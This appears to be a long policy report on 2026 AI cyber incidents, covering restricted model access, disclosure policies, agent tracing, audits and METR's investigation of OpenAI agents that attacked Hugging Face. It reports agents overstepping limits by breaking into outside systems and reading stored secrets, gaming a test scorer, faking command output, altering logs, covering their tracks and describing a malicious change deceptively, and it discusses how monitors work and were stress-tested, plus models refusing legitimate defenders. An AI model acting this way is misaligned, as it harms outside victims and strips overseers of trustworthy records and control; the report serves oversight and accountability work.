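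Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the project was adding about 150 organisations, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

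In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, the programme's roughly 200 members were at most one in a thousand of those who needed them. Small hosting companies, schools and volunteers with their own websites had to rely on what the members fixed.

At first, outsiders couldn't count on hearing what the members had found. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the members' agreements contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the members had asked for. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that in May Anthropic agreed to let members share findings with other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press. Sharing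 findings matters because organisations often use the same software, so a flaw that one finds usually endangers others.

Governments can also decide who gets a model. In June the Trump administration heard of a way around the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. It responded with export controls that stopped Anthropic from distributing that model or Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

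OpenAI restricted access to certain functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of withholding the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's advanced cyber functions first, followed by members of a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards for everyone else to block some legitimate security work.

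Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. Forlini also reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to favour organisations that may become large customers.

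OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described the programme's two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes some filters from OpenAI's general models for work such as investigating a breach. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%.

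Applicants to either tier must prove their identity and confirm that their work is authorised, and individual members have needed hardware security keys since September. The keys make it harder for a criminal to steal an account, but they don't keep a legitimate customer's agent inside its sandbox. OpenAI lists isolating the agent and limiting which systems it may touch among its "best practices". Both should be conditions of access, because outsiders will suffer if a customer ignores them.

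TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. Outsiders cannot press a developer to delay a release the way paying customers can press it to move faster.

### Does a head start protect the people left out?

The best argument for early access is that defenders need a head start on repairing flaws if other developers will soon have similarly capable models. Users often install a repair long after somebody finds the flaw, and capable models help attackers exploit flaws in the meantime. Willison (2026) found this convincing, titling his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

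*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, states that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Everybody who uses Firefox benefits from these fixes without joining the programme. This is a good answer to the objection that early access favours large organisations, because those organisations make much of the software that small ones use.

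The answer is less convincing for problems that only a system's owner can fix. In the 2026 incidents, agents got into systems by guessing a password, using exposed credentials and taking over a weakly protected application. Better software from Apple or Microsoft would not have prevented these break-ins. Anthropic points out that publicly available models can already find many flaws, but a hobbyist still needs time and skill to use those models.

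Leaving the choice to the developer also creates a problem, because a smaller organisation that it leaves out can't tell whether the reason was security or business. Amazon and Google, for example, were launch partners and have both invested in Anthropic, although they run so much of the internet's infrastructure that almost any selection would include them. Developers could reserve some places for organisations nominated by national cyber agencies and open-source foundations, but still refuse nominees with poor security, because every additional member makes it more likely that criminals will gain access.

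### How OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software

Outsiders without early access depend on others to report flaws in the software they use. OpenAI has had a written policy for this since September 2025. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI confirms that the flaw is real and prepares a report on its likely impact, the affected versions and, where possible, how to reproduce it.
2. A security engineer reviews the report. If an engineer found the flaw, a different one does the review.
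3. A programme manager keeps the records and handles contact with the software's maker.
4. OpenAI sends the report privately, normally by the method the maker prefers. It also checks whether it uses the software itself.
5. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's permission before publishing anything.

The policy has no fixed deadline for publication. OpenAI may publish without permission if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the maker is unlikely to act, or if the law requires it. It may also publish to protect itself, its users, third parties or the public, and it can inform national response teams without the maker's consent. The policy ends by stating that OpenAI may depart from it and that nobody should rely on it.

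This flexibility spares a volunteer from an arbitrary deadline, but users of the software don't know how long they might remain exposed. The policy also covers only software flaws. If an agent uses one to enter somebody's server, the policy provides for a report to the software's maker but not to the server's owner.

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw reported before 2027. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the target falls to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or earlier if a repair is ready, and to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic may give a maker 14 more days if it is making progress, and normally waits 30 days after a repair before publishing full technical details.

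### More reports than volunteers can handle

The shorter deadlines respond to a real danger, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw. But many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629 of those flaws, about 12%.

After the progress report in May, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims they couldn't check. Anthropic has since published more records, but the security vendor VulnCheck found that its lists of public identifiers didn't match each other and accounted for far fewer than the 421 repairs Anthropic claimed at the time. Maintainers can repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, which may explain some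 of the gap.

Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. At that rate, a volunteer who can work on only one flaw at a time could repair two within the new 30-day limit but would need the extension for a third. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

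*The pressure* (2026), a post by Daniel Stenberg, describes the load of security reports on curl, the data transfer tool he founded, which is part of billions of devices. In May his team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Most were detailed and of high quality, so he couldn't ignore them. The team had confirmed 12 flaws with about half of the release cycle still to go, and Stenberg wrote that he might have to cut his hours.

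Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that maintainers of many other projects had told him they saw the same trend. He added that people rarely say which AI tool they used. Many of these reports probably come from researchers using commercially available models, so a developer's promise to pace its own reports won't reduce those from outside researchers.

Developers could instead design their products to produce reports that take less work to handle. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source projects, asks people to demonstrate the flaw, test a proposed repair and have a human check everything before sending it. A model could prepare the demonstration and the tested repair whenever a customer uses it to look for flaws. Stenberg asks companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would give each of the 680 projects less than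 $6,000 if split equally.

### Can a site owner trace an agent?

Owners of websites mostly recognise automated visitors by their internet address and by a line of text in which the visiting program gives its name. The name can be false, and the address often leads only to a cloud company. A draft internet standard by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, would let agents sign their requests:

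1. The company behind the agent creates two matching cryptographic keys. It publishes one at a web address and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.

The website's operator can then tell that the request came from somebody whose key appears at that address, but not who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes adding a description of the agent that can include its purpose, its expected number of requests and an address for complaints. All of these details are optional, even the address for complaints, which an outsider would need most. That version expired on 27 November 2026.

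Signatures would have helped in some of the year's incidents. When OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face tokens in May, their requests went through OpenAI's web gateway, which could have signed every request automatically, whatever the agents were trying to do. In July the agents avoided the gateway, so Hugging Face would have seen no signature. Meunier and Major accept this limit and designed the system for honest operators. A website can't treat every unsigned request as an attack, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests either. If websites block all signed agents, operators will have a reason to stop signing.

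*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes credentials that also show who authorised an agent and what it may do. Developers would build the system for issuing them, customers would keep them up to date, and cloud companies would stop stolen credentials from working elsewhere. The credentials would help outsiders work out whether to complain to the customer or the developer.

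*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how to trace agents that don't identify themselves. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. The agent passes the phrase to its model, so the phrase appears in the developer's logs beside a customer's account. The body then asks the developer to search for the phrase within a short period. An operator trying to avoid detection could filter out odd phrases, so the researchers also hid signals in the topic and style of material that the agent needed for its task.

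In the experiments, simple phrases identified almost all agents whose operators weren't trying to hide. The line that Epoch AI set up for agents to message its staff would have been a good place for such a phrase. But the method works only if the agent is still active and the developer keeps logs. A hobbyist would also need an authorised body to take up the case.

### Should victims get special access?

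The victim of an attack may need access to a powerful model as well as the attacker's name. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, so it switched to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours instead of days. Hugging Face didn't say which models had refused, but Open Source For You (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It also reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the breach.

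David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to have a self-hosted model ready before an attack. Using one also kept the stolen credentials in Hugging Face's logs from leaving its machines.

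Sacks's argument goes too far, because a filter that stops a defender may also stop a criminal who makes the same request. But checking who is asking takes time that a victim doesn't have. Besides Hugging Face, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Platformer reports that the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations partly out of frustration over Hugging Face's experience.

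Developers could offer victims emergency access to the model for a few days, limited to analysing records of the attack. The victim's hosting company or a national response team could vouch for the victim, making it harder for an attacker to pose as one. If the developer's own agent caused the breach, the developer should also provide the agent's logs and staff who can explain them, whoever turns out to be liable.

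### When anyone can download the model

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking its developer, Z.ai, because Z.ai had released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can't withdraw such a model from people who have copies, and users can remove its safeguards. Where the model runs determines what an outsider can still ask for.

| | Restricted model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
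|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off a harmful user? | The developer | The hosting company, but the user can move elsewhere | Nobody without control of the machines |
| Who may have logs of the model's use? | The developer | The hosting company | Only the user |
| Can a victim use the model without the developer's approval? | No | Yes, if the hosting company allows it | Yes |

Chocron and colleagues' method can work on a hosting company's servers, but they exclude models that operators run on their own machines. Keeping a model on the developer's servers doesn't prevent misuse. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. But in such a case the developer can at least close the account and search its records.

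A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to do most of its work to protect outsiders beforehand. It should test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. It should also give defenders early access to the model and time to fix what they find. If the remaining danger is too great, it shouldn't publish the weights.

There may be little time to agree on such rules. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Anthropic benefits commercially if organisations fear such models, but Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, made a similar forecast. He told Gallagher and colleagues that he expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by early 2027.

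According to TechRadar, the US government has considered broader restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Remler noted that the other open models with comparable coding abilities, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, are also Chinese, so a ban could leave American victims without the kind of help Hugging Face used. Attackers could still download the models, since an American ban wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing them.

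## Who checks the developers, and what has changed?

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them, so those accounts need checking. A developer can review its own conduct or invite outside investigators, or the law can require an audit. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their internal procedures, and OpenAI has let outside investigators read its agents' records. Audits required by law are further off, and the annual audits in Illinois' SB 315 don't start until 2028.

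### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI ended its technical report of 26 August with a plan built around automated monitoring of what agents think and do. When the monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person has the authority to end the experiment. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

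If OpenAI meets both targets, about an hour will pass between detection and a pause. The agents at Hugging Face needed roughly 13 hours to get from running code in one place to administering several clusters, so a pause within about an hour of detection would have been fast enough to prevent much of the damage.

However, the rule's effectiveness depends on what staff consider a false alarm. The responders who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June could make the same decision under it. Contact with any machine that isn't an assigned target would be a clearer trigger, as in Irregular's tests.

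OpenAI labels the measures in its plan "changes made", but it had not finished several of them. The table combines information from the technical report and OpenAI's blog post of the same day.

| Measure | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the reasoning of agents that use tools in training and tests | In force for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Notifying staff within 30 minutes | A goal |
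| Pausing activity that staff can't clear within 30 minutes | In force for the most severe alerts |
| Cutting higher-risk work off from the internet | Partly in place |
| Ending a run automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Stopping one type of evaluation across the whole company | In development |
| Settling who may pause a run, restart it or notify affected parties | Promised |

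The last row matters most to outsiders. OpenAI promised a protocol to "clarify decision rights" over several matters, including notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It published that promise 15 days after learning of the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, and told the Australian government 15 days later.

The capability threshold in the first row makes sense if the danger is a sophisticated break-in, but it leaves out weaker models, which can also bother strangers, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its false murder tip. OpenAI says it eventually wants to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

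OpenAI says its current monitoring would have flagged the activity more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of that kind of behaviour. The result therefore shows that the monitor can recognise an attack OpenAI has studied, and is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing the monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities.

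### Who signs off inside the company?

Two bodies at OpenAI review this work. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the committee would oversee the review of the incident. The committee is independent of the managers who run the tests, but its members are still responsible for OpenAI, and outsiders with complaints against the company have no seat on it.

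The people who prepare evidence for such bodies were also changing. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This is thin evidence because it is an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Moving the duties doesn't necessarily weaken them, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible.

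OpenAI did make a real sacrifice by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them with its own attacks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI said in September that it had restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI itself decided that its repairs were good enough to restart, and the investigators it had invited in had no mandate to judge those repairs.

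### Anthropic's pause

On 31 August, Anthropic described changes it had already made. It had halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. It had also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and moved staff. OpenAI, by contrast, had yet to carry out much of its plan.

Anthropic deserves credit for halting before it had confirmed any break-ins, on weaker evidence than OpenAI's responders had on 27 June. But Anthropic had read OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, so it knew how badly such a run could end.

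Anthropic's review of its own records was less reassuring, since the company discovered the January break-in and its victim only because it was preparing for METR's outside review. The discovery came before METR had drawn any conclusions.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out the fullest outside investigation so far, at OpenAI. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. Their report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

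OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigators would study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI set the period to be examined. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the full range as 26 June to 13 July, with most of the work focused on the last seven days. OpenAI chose 26 June as the date a model first gained administrator access to the package service, but METR had no mandate to confirm that this was the first time.

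The investigators had planned to spend two days on the premises. Their early drafts had gaps because the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice to review more records and run further experiments, bringing the total to six days. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. These records still did not cover some of the activity connected with the attack.

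METR took no fee. It used OpenAI's models at OpenAI's expense and estimated the value at about $400,000, according to readers who quote its full report in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong. An investigator without free access would have had to pay for the models or read far less.

### What the transcripts showed

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours they had a method for producing the secret flag for any ExploitGym task. They kept attacking because they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how this scorer worked so that they could trick it.

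Most of the agents already had what they needed to produce an answer, which changes Hugging Face's account of an intruder looking for ExploitGym's solutions. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators also reported an estimate by the benchmark's creators that agents cannot exploit 30–40% of the targets through the intended flaw. This is a concern for anyone who runs the test, because the agent that started the July message board did so after deciding that it couldn't solve its task legitimately.

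Agents tampered with their own records, which is more worrying for future auditors. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of those examined, an agent had faked the output of a command. The examples METR saw were simple trials and easy to notice. Agents also changed some activity logs, but METR saw no sign that they had altered the original transcripts during the period it studied.

An auditor therefore needs logs that the agent cannot write to. An agent can also tamper with a victim's records. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported in October that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites. If an agent has erased the evidence from a victim's server, the developer may have the only complete record of what happened.

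### An investigation that relied on one of the suspects

Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR called its AI analysts "often-unreliable" and said it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied.

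In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change in harmless terms. The AI analyst that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change. METR found no evidence that either analyst intended to mislead.

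People caught and published the error in this case, but nobody knows how many similar misjudgements remain in material that no person read. Using another company's model for part of the reading would have given the investigators an independent comparison. It would also have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor, unless they ran an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines.

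### How much did OpenAI let them see?

Four weeks before its report, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would require, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The table compares METR's main requests with what it had at OpenAI.

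| What METR asked for in July | What it had at OpenAI in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model responsible for most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
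| A judgement on whether the planned remedies would work | Outside the scope |

OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were also outside METR's scope. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents. These limits exclude the questions on which OpenAI's conduct looks worst, such as why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

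It also leaves out 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets that day, according to noze, which points out that no one has independently investigated the episode. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected and that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. But CrowdStrike was OpenAI's adviser and gave its assurance privately, so outsiders have little to examine.

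OpenAI had a reason for some of the limits, because it had encrypted the research model and shut it down, and it told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a model that had just led an attack was sensible, but OpenAI could still have let investigators test it on an isolated computer. Otherwise, nobody can test what else the model might have done.

Some readers on LessWrong argued that the result was not independent at all, because OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report and decline to invite the investigators again. One reader thought METR should have withdrawn when it realised that the agents' cooperation began before the period it was allowed to study.

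Withdrawing would have been a mistake, because the public would then have had only OpenAI's version. METR also handled its weak position well. It listed what it had not examined, and its report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes heavy editing less likely. They are good evidence about the agents but no reassurance about the company's conduct, which the investigators had no permission to assess.

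### From visitors to resident evaluators

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised more lasting access to outside evaluators such as METR. They could then verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and assess how well its models are aligned (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this.

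An evaluator who works inside a company could help outsiders in a way a visiting evaluator cannot. METR arrived at OpenAI after the attack and read about it. An evaluator already there on 27 June, with the right to see alerts, could have asked whether the agents had contacted any system outside the company. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they check may come to see things as the staff do. Rotating evaluators would help, as would paying them from a fund the developer doesn't control.

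The work since the pledges looks so far more like a series of projects than a permanent presence. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October and the other in November, and took part in the three-week test of OpenAI's monitors. These projects are useful, but METR did similar work at Anthropic in March, well before the pledges. There is no mention in its list of publications up to 5 November of an evaluator taking up a standing post at either company, but the list is incomplete, so such a post may exist.

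METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it depends less on any single developer's money than it otherwise would. Other evaluators could do the same work, but few have the staff or the developers' trust, so a developer that fell out with METR would struggle to find a replacement that outsiders would believe.

Developers have good reason to worry that an evaluator with deep access will become a target for thieves. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, as OpenAI did, reduces this risk without hiding those records from the investigators.

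### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says that the three workers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that some of this involved an external organisation that evaluates AI models. The BBC understands that OpenAI did not fire them for raising safety concerns, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*. OpenAI has also said this publicly, without specifying what the workers did.

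Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays a fuller account of the allegation from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, partly through disappearing messages on Signal. The inquiry began after a September article about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats.

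The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In their joint letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and they urge OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

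The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss employees who give away its designs, and disappearing messages make an innocent explanation hard to prove. But OpenAI has not said which information it means, and the Wall Street Journal did not report that the dismissals were connected with the investigation. Greenblatt was both an official investigator and a researcher whom OpenAI's staff might have talked to anyway, so both accounts could be partly true.

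Whoever is right, an employee who has to explain to an investigator why nobody stopped a run will now wonder which answers could end their career. A written access agreement could prevent much of this by stating what staff may share, with whom and through which channel, and by protecting anyone who follows it. Investigators should also be able to interview staff without a manager present. These interviews will matter more if the reports about Astra's design are correct, because the agents' reasoning, which was METR's best evidence, may be harder to read.

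### What the law will require

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the incident at Hugging Face. As far as they know, everyone who has examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR.

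Aviation offers a model for investigating AI incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents whether or not the airline agrees, and can subpoena evidence. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, which encourages people to be frank, but claimants can use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI incidents would help the small company with the $50,000 bill, because it mainly lacks facts.

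Existing proposals concentrate on regular audits, such as the annual ones that Illinois' SB 315 provides for. An annual audit can show whether a developer follows its own procedures, but it is a slow way to discover a victim. If an agent entered somebody's server just after one audit, the next auditor might not look at the records for a year, much longer than the 84 days Australia waited for news of the Medicare intrusion.

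California's legislature has passed SB 813, which deals with independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. These are private expert bodies that the government approves to check developers. Supporters of this model have often proposed some protection in court for developers that pass, and an early version of SB 813 offered it for certain claims over injury and property damage. Outsiders should be wary of this protection, because a certificate issued in January is little assurance about a test that a careless evaluator connects to the internet in May, and the person harmed would have had no part in the certification. Developers may also prefer whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy.

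A second California bill, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report an auditor's misconduct. This could discourage lenient audits, although outsiders can only complain about audits whose contents they can see.

In July, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Accreditation would make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified, sympathetic auditor. But auditing a model's security is different from investigating what its agents did to an outside party.

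The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding than any of these bills. Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", so an outsider can't sue if a signatory chooses a weak auditor or never appoints one. It may still give boards a reason to ask managers what the company's AI agents have been doing.

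### What would make an audit useful to an outsider?

Requiring developers to undergo an audit doesn't determine what the auditor may do. If legislators don't specify this, the developer and the auditor will decide it by contract, as OpenAI and METR did, and the developer will have more bargaining power.

The auditor should be able to choose the scope, or at least extend it when the evidence calls for it. METR's review period ended on 13 July, although METR had indications that agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure afterwards. Developers will object that an auditor without limits could run up costs and gain access to trade secrets. A regulator could rule on disputed extensions, which would protect the developer without giving it a veto.

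Raw logs are essential, and so is a record of everything around the agent. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three types:

- system factors, such as what the model learned in training
- contextual factors, such as instructions planted in a web page
- cognitive factors, such as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

To tell these apart, they recommend giving investigators activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. At OpenAI, METR could study the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, a cognitive factor, and the influence of the message board, a contextual one. Training was outside METR's scope, although OpenAI reports that it had rewarded similar shortcuts during training. METR's report therefore describes the agents' behavior well but only weakly explains why they were inclined to behave that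 way.

Developers also have to keep this material long enough for someone to ask for it. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU's draft code called for an analysis of root causes without explaining how to do one or what information to use. A rule that specifically requires developers to keep agents' reasoning and tool records would be a practical start. A large developer would need a good deal of storage to comply, but OpenAI's search of 50 petabytes shows that much of the data already exists.

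Auditors should be able to publish by default. The developer should be able to ask the auditor to remove details of unrepaired flaws, personal data and real trade secrets, but the auditor should make the final decision and state what kind of material is missing. METR's opening statement about redactions is a good precedent for this disclosure, but OpenAI held the power to redact.

Finally, an auditor should be able to talk to the people affected. METR's two main sources were both OpenAI's records, and the extent of the damage was outside its scope. An investigator who could also question the Modal customer might have settled whether that customer's application had a weak key or none, and the owners of the six tokens used in May could have said when, if ever, somebody warned them. Some victims won't want to talk, and the auditor should respect that.

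An auditor reading raw logs may also find a victim whom the developer has missed or decided not to tell. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the auditor could report this only to the developer. The law should let the auditor warn the victim directly if the developer hasn't done so within a few days, even when the rest of the audit stays confidential.

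## How well do tests before release predict effects on outsiders?

An audit examines what a developer's agents have already done. To protect outsiders beforehand, a developer has to forecast, mainly from tests, what a model will do once customers are running it. A test's predictive validity is how well its result forecasts behaviour outside the test. Measuring it requires recording a prediction and later comparing it with what happened. There is little public evidence that anyone has yet done this for harm to outsiders.

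### Ability, tendency and damage

A cyber evaluation mainly measures what a model can do when somebody tells it to attack. The danger to outsiders also depends on how often the model attacks something nobody told it to attack, and on how much damage follows. A rough formula puts these together:

expected damage = number of runs × chance that a run targets an outsider × chance that the attempt succeeds × average cost of a success

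Suppose customers run an agent a million times, one run in 10,000 targets an outsider, a tenth of those attempts succeed, and each success costs its victim $50,000. The expected damage is $500,000. Of the numbers in this calculation, a cyber evaluation helps estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds.

AISI's hardest test of ability is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

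AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test ran without internet access, so this error affected nobody outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the test could also understate the models' ability, because a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the result.

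Even a model's abilities are hard to forecast. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on all 12 attempts.

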